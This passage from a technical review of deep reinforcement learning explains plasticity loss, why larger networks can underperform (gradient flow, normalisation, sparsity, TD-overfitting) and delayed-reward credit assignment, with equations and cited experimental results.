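Their remedy, ReDo, resets only the dormant neurons instead of the whole network. At regular intervals, it gives each dormant neuron new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. The neuron can then activate again, but it doesn't affect the network's output until training changes its outgoing weights. On 17 Atari games, DQN's performance collapsed at high replay ratios, but adding ReDo let the agent benefit from the extra updates.

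### Growing weights and shrinking steps

Weights tend to grow during training, and in networks with normalisation this slows learning. Suppose a layer has weights $w$ and a normalisation step rescales its output to a standard size. Multiplying $w$ by any positive number $c$ then makes no difference to what the network computes, so the loss is the same: $L(cw) = L(w)$. Such a layer is scale-invariant. Differentiating both sides with respect to $w$ gives

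$$\nabla L(cw) = \frac{1}{c}\nabla L(w)$$

The gradient therefore shrinks as the weights grow. Only the direction of $w$ affects the output, and a small step turns $w$ by an angle of roughly the step's length divided by the length of $w$. For plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, that angle is

$$\frac{\eta\,\lVert\nabla L(cw)\rVert}{\lVert cw\rVert} = \frac{1}{c^2}\cdot\frac{\eta\,\lVert\nabla L(w)\rVert}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

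The *effective learning rate* is proportional to $\eta/\lVert w\rVert^2$. If the weight norm triples, the gradient is a third as large and acts on a vector three times as long, so each step changes the layer's behaviour a ninth as much. *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning* (2024) studies this relation.

Without a counteracting force, the growth is automatic. Changing the length of $w$ doesn't change the loss, so the gradient is always at right angles to $w$. By Pythagoras's theorem, each step then makes $w$ longer:

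$$\lVert w_{t+1}\rVert^2 = \lVert w_t\rVert^2 + \eta^2\lVert\nabla L(w_t)\rVert^2$$

The effect is weaker with Adam, the optimiser most deep RL agents use. Adam divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, which cancels the first factor of three, so tripling the norm makes the effective steps about three times smaller. Gradually shrinking steps can help a network settle on a solution when the dataset is fixed, but they handicap an agent whose targets keep changing. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every update, limits the norm's growth.

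### Which changes are causes?

A trained network may have low-rank features, dormant neurons and large weights all at once, and any of these could be a side effect rather than a cause of lost plasticity. In 2023, Lyle and colleagues tested these possible causes on small RL tasks built from image datasets, in which the agent sees a picture and is rewarded for choosing the matching action. Neither weight norm, feature rank nor the number of dead neurons explained the loss of plasticity across tasks.

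The evidence was stronger for a change in the loss landscape, meaning how the loss varies as the parameters change. When this landscape curves sharply, a step of ordinary size can overshoot. Training made the landscape sharper than random parameter changes of the same size did, so the sharpness came from learning and not simply from moving away from the initial parameters. Layer normalisation, which should smooth the landscape, was among the most effective remedies and substantially improved DQN's performance on Atari.

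The optimiser can also cause damage by taking oversized steps. Adam's update is roughly $\alpha\,\hat m/(\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon)$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $\hat m$ is a running average of the gradient, $\hat v$ is a slower running average of its square, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Suppose the gradient is close to zero because the network has fitted its labels. If the labels then change, the gradient may jump to a large, steady value. With the common decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999 for the two averages, $\hat m$ reaches 72% of its new level after 12 updates, while $\sqrt{\hat v}$ reaches only 11%. The steps are then more than six times their normal size.

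In a network memorising random image labels, this burst silenced most of the ReLU neurons after a few changes of labels. Using a larger $\epsilon$ and averaging $\hat v$ over fewer steps prevented it. DQN has long used a large $\epsilon$, perhaps because researchers found by trial and error that it worked.

Lyle and colleagues found in 2024 that several mechanisms can each cause a network to lose its ability to learn, which explains why no single proposed cause had fit all the evidence. One of these mechanisms can arise even when the labels don't change. They trained networks to fit fixed random targets with a constant added to all of them, then gave the networks new targets. The larger the constant had been, the worse the networks learned the new targets. The networks seem to have stored the constant in one direction of their features, which then became much larger than the others.

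An agent's value estimates tend to rise as it improves, and they rise enormously when they diverge, as in Hussing and colleagues' priming experiments. Large targets could therefore account for much of the plasticity loss in value-based agents. If so, the critic diverges before the network loses plasticity.

The size of each change also matters. Lyle and colleagues randomised between 1% and 100% of an image dataset's labels at a time, keeping the total number of changed labels the same. Changing 1% at a time did almost no harm, but changing 10% at a time was much worse. A sudden change shifts the inputs to each neuron, which can leave a ReLU dead or "linearised", meaning that it receives only positive inputs and passes them on unchanged. A linearised ReLU still has a gradient and isn't counted as dormant, but it adds nothing to the range of functions the network can represent.

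Layer normalisation keeps the neurons' inputs in a suitable range, and weight decay limits weight growth. Together they almost eliminated plasticity loss on various artificial tasks and improved results on Atari.

### A theory of lost rank and shrinking gradients

In 2026, Wu and colleagues, whose Sample Weight Decay method favours recent experience, tried to derive plasticity loss mathematically. They treat each round of RL training as a new task that starts from the previous round's solution, and they identify two things that can then go wrong.

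The first concerns the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a table that describes how training on one input changes the prediction for another. For a network $f$ with parameters $\theta$, its entries are

$$K_{ij} = \nabla_\theta f(x_i) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x_j)$$

For small steps, the predictions change by approximately $-\eta K e$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $K$ is the kernel and $e$ is the list of current errors. Suppose two states have identical gradients, so that all four entries of $K$ are 1. Any update then moves both predictions by the same amount. Training can correct them if both are too low by 1, but if one is too low by 1 and the other too high by 1, $Ke$ is zero and neither prediction changes. The kernel has rank 1 instead of 2, so the network can't learn to tell the two states apart.

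A sufficiently large network with random parameters almost certainly has a full-rank kernel, and proofs that gradient descent can fit any labels rely on this. An RL network starts each round from trained parameters, so the guarantee no longer applies. This gives a reason why the rank might collapse, though it doesn't prove that it will.

The second problem is the $1/k$ term, the fading influence of the newest episode in a buffer that keeps everything. If the network has fully fitted the previous round, the gradient at the start of round $k$ is

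$$\nabla L_k = \frac{1}{k}\nabla L_{\text{new}} + \text{(gradient from changed targets)}$$

where $L_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on the newest episode alone. The gradient shrinks as $1/k$ only if the second term is zero. In the theory, this holds at the last step of an episode, where the label is just the reward. At earlier steps the bootstrapped labels keep changing, and the gradient can stay large. Adam also rescales small gradients, which should offset some of the shrinkage.

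A low-rank kernel is a fault in the network that a probe task can detect, whereas the $1/k$ term comes from the mix of data in the buffer. A network could therefore do well on every probe task and still learn slowly from its newest experience. This would explain why replaying recent steps more often can help without repairing the network.

A high-rank kernel doesn't ensure learning either. Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* by constructing a network that has 98 independent features for 100 inputs but doesn't respond to the remaining two. If the network's predictions are wrong only on those two inputs, it never improves, even though its rank is nearly perfect. With suitable settings, a wide enough random network would almost certainly remove most of the error in one step.

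They also tested which measures can predict how much a trained network will improve on a given task. On a regression task with slowly changing inputs, the effective rank of the features correctly predicted which of two networks would improve more 70% of the time, compared with 77% for the NTK rank, 67% for the share of active neurons and 50% for guessing. On a task with scrambled images of digits, the share of active neurons was right only 35% of the time. A new measure that combines the size of the gradient with its consistency across batches was right 99% of the time on the regression task and 91% on the digit task. Unlike the other three, it uses the new task's labels. How well a network can learn therefore depends partly on what it has to learn. All these tests were in supervised learning, so they don't show how well the measure would work in RL.

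### When the critic fails first

*Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, October 2026) compared gradual plasticity loss with diverging value estimates in the same agents. Bordne and Biedenkapp trained SAC on three simulated robots and added controlled amounts of random noise to the agent's observations or actions. They defined plasticity as the share of the initial loss on a probe task that a fixed amount of training removes, so 1 means all of the loss is removed and 0 means none is.

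On a four-legged running task, most training runs that learned nothing had lost nearly all plasticity in the critic, and more observation noise led to more such runs. On a humanoid walking task, many runs failed with only mild plasticity loss. On an easier two-legged running task, noise left the critic more plastic on average, perhaps because it kept the agent from settling on a simple behaviour too early.

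The standard agent's value estimates on the four-legged robot diverged under the strongest observation noise, and training did not recover. Hussing and colleagues had found the same failure, instability in TD learning, in agents with high replay ratios. Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that a stable critic matters more in these settings than preventing overfitting to early, noisy samples. Their evidence comes mainly from one robot, since no comparable divergence occurred on the humanoid.

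Regular resets were the best remedy under observation noise, and their advantage grew as the noise increased. Adding layer normalisation to the resets made the overall results worse at every level of observation noise, although each method had helped on its own in earlier work. Agents with both methods kept losing plasticity slowly after each reset, while agents with resets alone eventually stopped losing it.

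### PPO and the shrinking spread of actions

On-policy agents can lose plasticity even though they don't use a replay buffer. The best-known demonstration is *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). In its Slippery Ant test, a simulated four-legged robot has to walk while the friction of the ground changes every two million steps. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) summarises the original results and repeats the experiment. Standard PPO learned to walk and then collapsed. Changing how Adam averages gradients delayed the collapse, and a penalty on large weights prevented it. The best method in the original study combined this penalty with continual backpropagation, which gives new random values to a small fraction of little-used weights.

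Grieco and colleagues trace much of this to a single setting. In continuous control, PPO usually draws each action from a bell curve. The network supplies the mean $\mu(s)$, and a learned parameter $\sigma$ sets the spread. As the agent becomes more confident, $\sigma$ shrinks. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to the mean is

$$\frac{a - \mu(s)}{\sigma^2}$$

A typical action lies about $\sigma$ away from the mean, so the gradient's size is about $1/\sigma$. The curvature of the loss grows as $1/\sigma^2$, so halving $\sigma$ doubles the gradient and quadruples the curvature. As $\sigma$ keeps shrinking, the usual learning rate becomes too large for stable training. On a simulated robot arm, the measured exponents were slightly above 1 for the gradient and around 2 for the curvature, close to these predictions.

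In Slippery Ant, $\sigma$ collapsed along with reward, and the two most successful remedies both kept $\sigma$ higher. Grieco and colleagues then trained standard PPO without the weight penalty but set $\sigma$ to the values it had taken in the runs with the penalty. This reproduced the penalty's benefit. When they compared the final policies with the random spread switched off, continual backpropagation scored about 20% lower than the other two methods, the reverse of the original ranking.

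A small $\sigma$ makes updates unstable and reduces exploration. In another run, $\sigma$ collapsed as usual, but the learning rate fell in proportion to $\sigma^2$. This prevented the reward from collapsing, but it stayed slightly above 2,000, while the better methods reached about 4,000. The lack of exploration probably accounts for part of that gap. An agent that has stopped trying new actions can look like a network that has lost its ability to learn. This result covers PPO with Gaussian policies and doesn't extend to DQN, which has no $\sigma$.

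### Supervised networks lose plasticity too

If networks lost their ability to learn only because their data and labels changed, a language model trained on a fixed mixture of text should keep that ability. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, June 2026) tested this on eight models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the tables that represent word fragments.

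Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues first trained the models on changing data. They trained each model on 5 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of English, then the same amount of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, and then repeated the cycle with fresh text. Some models went through dozens of these cycles. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which was not in the main training data, measured how quickly its loss fell, and then discarded the copy.

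At first, most models got better at learning Vietnamese, because knowledge of other languages helped. Eventually all of them got worse. The 5-million-parameter model declined from the first cycle onward, and the 83-million-parameter model only after the seventh. The point at which the decline began roughly followed a power law:

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \cdot P^{0.8269}$$

Here $P$ is the number of parameters and $T$ is the number of 5-billion-token blocks of training. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies $T$ by about 1.77, so larger models last longer, but $T$ grows more slowly than $P$. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. That roughly matches Springer and colleagues' 2025 finding that billion-parameter models became harder to fine-tune when their initial training went beyond 2 trillion tokens.

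The fit uses only eight models, and two of them lie well off the line. A larger model also gains more from other languages, which can hide the start of a decline, so the turning point doesn't measure plasticity loss alone. The baseline is the same model after its first cycle, not an untrained network, so a model past its turning point might still learn Vietnamese faster than one starting from scratch. This is a weaker form of plasticity loss than the one in Sokar's imitation test.

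Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues then trained the three smallest models they reported for this test, with 5, 12 and 27 million parameters, on a constant mixture of all eight languages. These models also declined. The largest of the three fell below its starting level after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when the languages alternated. Plasticity loss can therefore occur without non-stationarity, but non-stationarity can make it happen sooner. The training runs were extremely long, with more than 17,000 tokens per parameter for the 27-million-parameter model.

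None of the usual internal measures reliably tracked the decline in learning. In the 106-million-parameter model, the average weight shrank during part of this decline. Dormant neurons made up more than 95% of one layer in the 53-million-parameter model, but in the 12-million-parameter model their number stopped rising while performance continued to fall.

Plasticity loss is a general risk of long training, and RL makes it worse through bootstrapped labels, large and growing targets, sudden changes and repeated training on the same data. Plasticity loss can explain why an agent stops gaining from longer runs or more updates per step. It is a poor explanation for why a larger network would do worse than a smaller one, because larger networks kept their plasticity longer in the 2022 digit experiments, in Dohare and colleagues' supervised tests and in the language models.

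## Why can a larger network do worse than a smaller one?

Larger networks tend to keep their plasticity longer than small ones, yet many agents get worse when researchers add layers. One likely reason is that the training signal is too weak, too strong or distorted by the time it reaches the early layers of a deep network. Researchers in supervised learning met this problem first and largely solved it, but most deep RL agents kept older network designs for years.

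### How gradients pass through layers

To adjust a layer, the optimiser needs to know how that layer's output affects the loss. It works backwards from the last layer using the chain rule. Let $h_k$ be the list of numbers that layer $k$ produces, $m$ the last layer and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss. Then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_\ell} = \left(J_m J_{m-1} \cdots J_{\ell+1}\right)^{\top} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_m}, \qquad \text{where } J_k = \frac{\partial h_k}{\partial h_{k-1}}$$

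The Jacobian $J_k$ is a table of how much each output of layer $k$ changes with each of its inputs. The gradient for an early layer therefore contains one Jacobian for every layer above it.

Such products can shrink or grow exponentially with depth. If each Jacobian halves the gradient, ten layers reduce it to about a thousandth of its size, and the early layers hardly learn. This problem is called a vanishing gradient. ReLU neurons can make it worse, because no gradient passes through a neuron that outputs zero. If each Jacobian instead makes the gradient 1.5 times larger, ten layers make it 58 times larger, and the updates overshoot, which is called an exploding gradient. Wider layers also need smaller starting weights, because a neuron's output varies more when it adds up more inputs.

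A long product of Jacobians can also lose information about the gradient's direction. Suppose each Jacobian preserves one component of the gradient and halves another. After ten layers, the second component has shrunk about a thousandfold relative to the first. Adam and similar optimisers rescale small gradients, which can restore the overall size but usually not the balance between the components.

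Researchers in supervised learning dealt with these problems using careful starting weights, normalisation and residual blocks. A residual block adds its result to its input, so $h_k = h_{k-1} + F(h_{k-1})$. Its Jacobian is $I + J_F$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $J_F$ is the Jacobian of $F$. The chain rule multiplies the Jacobians of successive blocks, and the expanded product always includes the term $I$, so part of the gradient reaches every layer unchanged.

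### Changing labels and deep networks

Creus Castanyer and colleagues tested how network size and changing targets interact. They began with image classifiers for CIFAR-10. Each had six convolutional layers (which scan an image for local patterns) followed by a stack of fully connected layers. They varied the depth and width of this stack, from 2.4 million to 80 million parameters.

With fixed labels, shallow and deep classifiers both fitted the data well, and their gradients were similar in size. The team then shuffled the labels at regular intervals. After each shuffle, the shallow networks partly recovered their accuracy, but the deeper ones collapsed. With shuffling, the deeper and wider networks also had smaller gradients.

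The next experiment used the same stacks in PQN, the value-based algorithm without a replay buffer or target network. On two Atari games, shallow agents earned high returns, but returns collapsed in deeper ones. In the deeper networks, gradients almost vanished, more neurons were dormant, and the features had a lower effective rank. DQN and Rainbow, which adds six improvements to DQN, also got worse as their networks grew. Most of the Atari results average only three random seeds (runs from different random starting points), but chance is unlikely to explain the same pattern in three algorithms.

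These measurements don't show that small gradients caused the poor play. The gradients may be small because an agent that almost never scores has little to predict, which keeps its TD errors small. The image experiment is better evidence on this point, because the classifier receives labels however badly it performs. PQN's layer normalisation did not prevent the collapse.

### Two repairs

If poor gradient flow causes the collapse, improving the flow should restore performance. Creus Castanyer and colleagues tried to improve it in two ways. The first was to add *multi-skip connections*. An ordinary skip connection spans only one or two layers, but multi-skip connections send the output of the convolutional layers directly to every fully connected layer, which gives each one a short path back to the convolutional layers.

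The second was a different optimiser. A second-order optimiser changes the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta H^{-1} g$$

where $g$ is the gradient, $\eta$ the learning rate, and $H$ a matrix describing how the loss curves. Dividing by the curvature lengthens steps in flat directions and shortens them in steep ones. Adam makes a similar correction for each parameter separately, but it ignores how parameters interact.

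The full curvature matrix is far too large to use. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights, so its curvature matrix has about 69 billion entries. A Kronecker-factored optimiser approximates it with two 512-by-512 matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs.

Each remedy alone kept PQN trainable at every depth and width in the study. With both remedies, the image classifiers also recovered quickly after each shuffle. The team then ran PQN with both remedies on 57 Atari games for 200 million frames, with three seeds per game. It beat standard PQN in 90% of the games, with a median relative improvement of 83.27%. A similar set of changes improved PPO in 83.64% of the games, with a median gain of 31.40%, though those changes included layer normalisation.

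The remedies also helped shallow networks, so these gains reflect more than better scaling. In a test on ten games, the complete method averaged 0.58 on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human level. Eight of the nine single changes tested as alternatives, including weight decay and different activation functions, averaged below zero. The ninth, a learning rate twelve times the default, averaged 0.16 and beat the complete method in *Kung Fu Master*, so some of the standard agent's failure at large sizes may come from settings that researchers had chosen for small networks.

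Not every second-order optimiser helps. Shampoo also uses curvature information, but it performed poorly even after extensive tuning. Better gradient flow clearly matters, but it isn't yet known which property of the successful optimiser explains its success.

### When gradients explode instead

In off-policy agents, large gradients can make a larger network do worse. *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* compares three critic designs on simulated dogs, which are among the hardest bodies to control. The plain design is an ordinary stack of layers. The spectral design is Bjorck and colleagues' network, which limits how much each layer can amplify its input. BroNet combines residual blocks with layer normalisation. All three used the same learning algorithm.

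| | BroNet | Spectral | Plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final return (maximum 1,000) | 763.5 | 73.5 | 167 |
| Size of the gradient | 35.5 | 88 | 96,100 |
| Average value estimate | 58 | 154 | 120,000 |
| TD error | 0.38 | 43,100 | 60,300,000 |

The plain critic's value estimates diverged, and its gradients became enormous. Hussing and colleagues found the same failure at high replay ratios. Fresh data can correct such overestimates in PQN, which may explain why PQN's gradients vanished instead.

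The spectral critic had moderate gradients but a very large TD error, and it scored even lower than the plain one. Moderate gradients are therefore not enough for good performance. The BroNet paper concludes that a single cause for these failures is hard to identify.

### Agents that improved with size

From 2023, several agents performed better with larger networks. The first was BBF, which Schwarzer and colleagues designed for the Atari benchmark with about two hours of play per game. They replaced the usual three-layer convolutional network with a 15-layer residual one and made each layer four times wider. BBF's performance improved up to that width and was about the same at eight times the original width. The performance of SR-SPR, the earlier agent they built it on, peaked at one to two times its normal width and then collapsed.

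BBF scored about twice as high as SR-SPR with nearly the same amount of computation. *Reinforcement Learning* ranks BBF's changes by importance and puts the larger network first. The network's design also mattered, because the residual network beat the older one at every width even though the older one had about 50% more parameters. But BBF also needed stronger resets, weight decay and a target network. Earlier agents on this benchmark had often worked without a target network, which became essential once the network was large.

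BRO, a 2024 method for robot control, uses a critic with about 5 million parameters, roughly seven times as many as a typical SAC critic. In tests of critics from 0.55 million to 26 million parameters, performance rose steeply up to about 5 million and then levelled off. On dog and humanoid tasks, BRO matched the best earlier method's scores with about 40% as many environment steps. BRO's network helped little in standard SAC, which lacks the resets, weight decay and more optimistic exploration that BRO adds.

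*SimBa*, also from 2024, obtained large gains by changing only the network. SimBa rescales each part of the observation to a standard range, passes it through residual blocks, and normalises the result before the output layer. On three humanoid tasks, SAC with a plain network got worse as the network grew from 0.1 million to 17 million parameters, while SAC with SimBa improved throughout. On the hard dog and humanoid tasks, adding only residual connections to the plain network raised its average return by 50 points and adding only layer normalisation raised it by 150, but the complete design raised it by 550.

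The SimBa paper attributes this to *simplicity bias*, a tendency to learn smooth functions that generalise well. It found that designs whose untrained networks computed smoother functions scaled better. But it compared only four designs, and residual connections and normalisation also improve gradient flow, so the correlation can't show which effect is responsible.

SimbaV2 applies stricter normalisation. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rescale each weight vector to length 1 after every update:

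$$w \leftarrow \frac{w - \eta\,\nabla_w \mathcal{L}}{\lVert w - \eta\,\nabla_w \mathcal{L}\rVert}$$

The weights in SimbaV2 can't grow, so the effective learning rate no longer shrinks as training continues. In the original SimBa, the effective learning rate rose in the early layers and fell in the output layers, while in SimbaV2 it stayed steady in both.

SimbaV2 also trains the critic like a classifier, so that it predicts probabilities for a range of possible returns instead of a single value. With a squared-error loss, a prediction that is wrong by 1,000 produces a gradient 1,000 times larger than one that is wrong by 1. With the classification loss, the gradient for each output lies between −1 and 1, so one extreme target can't dominate an update.

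Lee and colleagues enlarged the critic from 0.3 million to 17.8 million parameters. On the dog and humanoid tasks, both SimBa and SimbaV2 improved with size. On five harder humanoid tasks, SimBa levelled off while SimbaV2 kept improving. Across 57 control tasks, SimbaV2 scored 0.892 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.780 for SimBa, the best earlier method. SimbaV2's score dropped to 0.846 with a squared-error loss and to 0.809 without normalised inputs. Resets, which had been essential in BRO, made SimbaV2 slightly worse.

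*V-Simba* (2026) applies these designs to control from camera images, where removing any one of the normalisation, the residual connections or the classification loss lowered performance. *Momba* (2026) uses the SimbaV2 design for agents with several objectives. But making a standard network larger still doesn't reliably improve performance. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (November 2026) examines whether averaging several networks could offset the sample efficiency lost by enlarging them.

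### Fewer connections, better scaling

In *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) found that SimBa, too, got worse beyond about 17 million parameters on four of the hardest dog and humanoid tasks. Creus Castanyer and colleagues also saw SimBa decline as it grew, but it kept improving with size when they used the Kronecker-factored optimiser.

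Ma and colleagues found a simpler remedy. Before training, they deleted a random share of the network's connections and never restored them. In networks of 109 million parameters, deleting more connections, up to 90%, raised returns to as much as 40% above those of the full network. Networks of 4.5 million parameters gained a little from light deletion but got worse with heavy deletion.

They also found that large networks with many missing connections beat smaller, fully connected ones with the same number of trainable parameters, so the number of units isn't the problem. In a fully connected layer, every unit affects every unit in the next layer, so an update for one state easily disturbs the predictions for others. Removing connections reduces this interference. It also raised the effective rank of the critic's features, which had fallen when they enlarged the fully connected network.

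Other successful changes also restrict how the parts of a network interact. Ma and colleagues cite work in which gradual pruning, the removal of a large network's smallest weights, greatly improved value-based agents. They also cite work on mixtures of experts, which replace one large layer with several smaller networks and a learned rule for dividing the input among them. Agents with this design gained more from extra parameters, but the separate experts may not be the main reason. In *Don't Flatten, Tokenize!* (2025), Sokar and colleagues traced the benefit to keeping image features in separate groups instead of flattening them into one long list.

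A toy experiment by Zhuang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, suggests why such limits suit RL in particular. They kept a critic's random starting weights $W_0$ fixed and trained only a small correction:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

Here $A$ has $r$ rows and $B$ has $r$ columns. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, $r = 1$ leaves 1,024 trainable numbers instead of 262,144.

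Training all the weights gave the lowest error when the critic learned from the true values, but the restricted version did better when the critic learned from bootstrapped targets and off-policy data, and $r = 1$ did best. Both versions contain the same number of weights, so the higher error came from being free to change all of them while fitting unreliable targets. This is only a toy problem with five seeds, but it isolates the difference between supervised learning and RL unusually well.

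At larger sizes, a good architecture may not be enough to prevent worse performance. *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested critics with 33 million and 139 million parameters. Most designs got much worse at these sizes when fully connected, especially those without residual connections. The most reliable method was dynamic sparse training, which leaves out most connections but changes which ones are present during training.

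### Why enlarging the critic helps more

Most of these gains came from larger critics. In the SimBa tests, making the critic wider or deeper generally improved performance, while enlarging the actor tended to lower it. BRO showed the same pattern. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026) enlarged the actor from 290,000 parameters to 106 million while keeping the critic the same size. The larger actor could be trained with the same settings, but it did not improve performance much.

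SimBa suggests that the actor's task is simpler than the critic's, because the actor needs to find good actions for each state, whereas the critic has to predict the value of many actions, including poor ones.

Another reason is probably how the actor learns. In SAC, the actor changes its action in the direction that raises the critic's value estimate. *FERPO* (Sanokowski, Sarmadi and Khadiv, 2026) points out that a critic can predict values accurately and still be wrong about this direction. For example, two actions may have true values of 10.0 and 10.1, while the critic predicts 10.1 and 10.0. Both predictions are within 1%, but they push the actor toward the worse action. A larger actor can't correct this error and may follow it more closely. A better critic improves both the actor's updates and the critic's own bootstrapped targets.

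The actor can still be too small. *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025) found that shrinking the actor lowered performance and made the critic overfit more. A small actor also chose less varied actions, which may narrow the range of data the critic learns from.

The evidence for on-policy agents is more mixed. In *RN-D* (2026), widening PPO's actor from 64 units to 128 or 256 sped up learning on a humanoid task, but the final score with 512 units was no higher and sometimes slightly lower. *Deconstructing Actor-Critic* (2026) found that widening the critic from 64 to 256 units made results more consistent between runs, whatever the learning rate.

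### TD-overfitting

With a suitable architecture, the small networks can be the ones that fail. Fu and colleagues trained BRO and SimbaV2 critics with widths from 256 to 4,096 units, varying the batch size and the replay ratio. They measured the TD error on the training data and on held-out transitions.

Larger batches lowered the training error at every network size, but in small networks they raised the error on transitions not used for training. In large networks, both errors fell until the batches became extremely large. Fu and colleagues call the failure in small networks *TD-overfitting*. TD-overfitting differs from the diverging values that Hussing and colleagues found, where the error was large even on the training data.

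One proposed explanation for why large batches hurt small networks is that a small network has limited capacity and has to use the same features for many different states. A large batch gives a precise gradient, so the network fits the current targets for the sampled states more closely, but its estimates for other states get worse. The target network then copies the weights, and these errors enter the next targets. Smaller batches give noisier gradients, so the network follows its poor targets less closely. A large network can treat states more separately and produces better targets, so it benefits from fitting them precisely.

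To test this, Fu and colleagues added a second, passive critic that learned to match the main critic's targets but didn't affect them or the agent's behaviour. When the main critic was small, even a large passive critic had a high error on the separate transitions. When the main critic had 2,048 units per layer, a passive critic with only 512 or 1,024 could match its targets quite well. The quality of the targets therefore mattered more than the size of the network fitting them. Unlike in supervised learning, a larger network in TD learning can improve its own targets.

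The largest batch size that avoids TD-overfitting follows the formula

$$B(\sigma, N) \approx \frac{a}{\sigma^{\alpha}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + b N^{-\beta}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the replay ratio, $N$ is the model size, and the other symbols are fitted constants. Besides falling with the replay ratio, as Rybkin and colleagues had found, the best batch size rises with model size up to a ceiling. At 8 updates per step, it varied about fortyfold between the smallest and largest networks. Researchers who enlarge a network but keep its old batch size may therefore underestimate the benefit, though a moderately wrong batch size costs little.

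### Dividing compute between size and updates

Fu and colleagues then extended Rybkin and colleagues' formula for the number of environment steps an agent needs to reach a given return:

$$D(\sigma, N) \approx D_{\min} + \left(\frac{a}{\sigma}\right)^{\alpha} + \left(\frac{b}{N}\right)^{\beta}$$

The constants here are fitted separately from those in the batch-size formula. The new last term is the extra data needed because the network is too small. More updates don't shrink this term, so raising only the replay ratio eventually saves almost no additional data.

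Since compute is proportional to $\sigma \cdot N \cdot D$, the cheapest combination for a fixed amount of data is the one where

$$\alpha\left(\frac{a}{\sigma}\right)^{\alpha} = \beta\left(\frac{b}{N}\right)^{\beta}$$

If the two exponents are equal, the penalties for too few updates and for a small network should be equal too. Reaching the same return with less data then requires both a larger network and more updates.

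At the same compute budget, agents that scaled only the replay ratio needed 26% more data on average than those that followed the fitted split, and agents that scaled only the network needed 11% more. As a starting point, Fu and colleagues recommend enlarging the network and raising the replay ratio slightly. BRO's results support this. A 26-million-parameter critic with one update per step clearly beat a small critic with 15 updates per step, and took about a third of the time.

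The best split varies between tasks, and many combinations do almost equally well. When the team predicted results for larger networks and higher replay ratios than those in the fit, the data estimates were off by 18% on average. The work used only simulated robots and architectures that already scaled well, so the formula doesn't apply to a plain network that gets worse as it grows.

### Is the fault in RL or in old architectures?

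There is strong evidence that the old architectures were a cause. Residual blocks and normalisation were standard in supervised learning long before they became common in deep RL, and adding them made larger networks perform better than smaller ones instead of worse. SimBa did this without changing the learning algorithm. In several domains, earlier tests of whether RL scales had used networks that few people would have chosen for a large supervised model.

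But the same plain networks learned CIFAR-10 well at every depth when the labels stayed fixed. They failed only when the labels changed, so depth and architecture alone can't explain the result. Targets always change in RL too, but the failure didn't require RL, since the shuffled-label experiment has no rewards, policy or bootstrapping.

The remedies from supervised learning did not transfer automatically either. In Bjorck and colleagues' tests, they often made SAC worse. PQN collapsed despite its layer normalisation, and SimBa declined beyond about 17 million parameters. In the toy experiment with restricted weights, the extra freedom helped with true values but did harm with bootstrapped ones.

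The most plausible explanation is that RL's changing, self-generated targets expose network weaknesses that are harmless when labels are fixed. Better architectures therefore remove much of the problem but not its source. With these architectures, critics of 5 million to 20 million parameters train reliably in simulated control, where a few hundred thousand parameters used to be normal. At around 100 million parameters, success still depends on a sparsely connected network or a special optimiser, while supervised networks of that size routinely train without either.

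## Why are delayed rewards harder to learn from as tasks get longer?

Better network designs let a critic fit its training targets more accurately, but the agent still has to work out which of its earlier actions led to a reward. Researchers call this problem *credit assignment*. For example, a robot that gets out of a maze after 4,000 steps receives one reward at the end, but one turn near the start may have mattered more than the next thousand steps combined.

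Delayed rewards are often sparse too, but delay and sparsity are different problems. A reward is delayed if it arrives long after the action that caused it, and sparse if most steps or episodes bring no reward. A greenhouse controller rewarded every day for plant growth has delayed rewards that aren't sparse, because today's growth depends on how it watered the plants two weeks ago. An agent trying to open a lock with a thousand possible codes gets a sparse reward with no delay, because the lock opens as soon as it enters the right one.

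Delayed rewards make learning harder even when the agent already has plenty of successes, whereas sparse rewards are mainly a problem of exploration, because an agent has to find a reward before it can learn from it. With delayed rewards, the agent can either wait for the outcome and credit every action with the observed return, which is noisy, or bootstrap from its own estimates, which lets errors build up.

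### Noise in the observed return

Suppose an episode consists of 100 choices between A and B. The agent makes each choice independently, with equal probability. Only the 37th choice affects the reward, which comes at the end of the episode and is 1 for A and 0 for B. The agent doesn't know which choice matters.

Each choice has its own parameter, the log-odds of picking A. The gradient of the log-probability is $+\tfrac12$ if the agent picked A and $-\tfrac12$ if it picked B. The agent subtracts the average reward, one half, as a baseline, so it multiplies this gradient by $+\tfrac12$ after a success and by $-\tfrac12$ after a failure.

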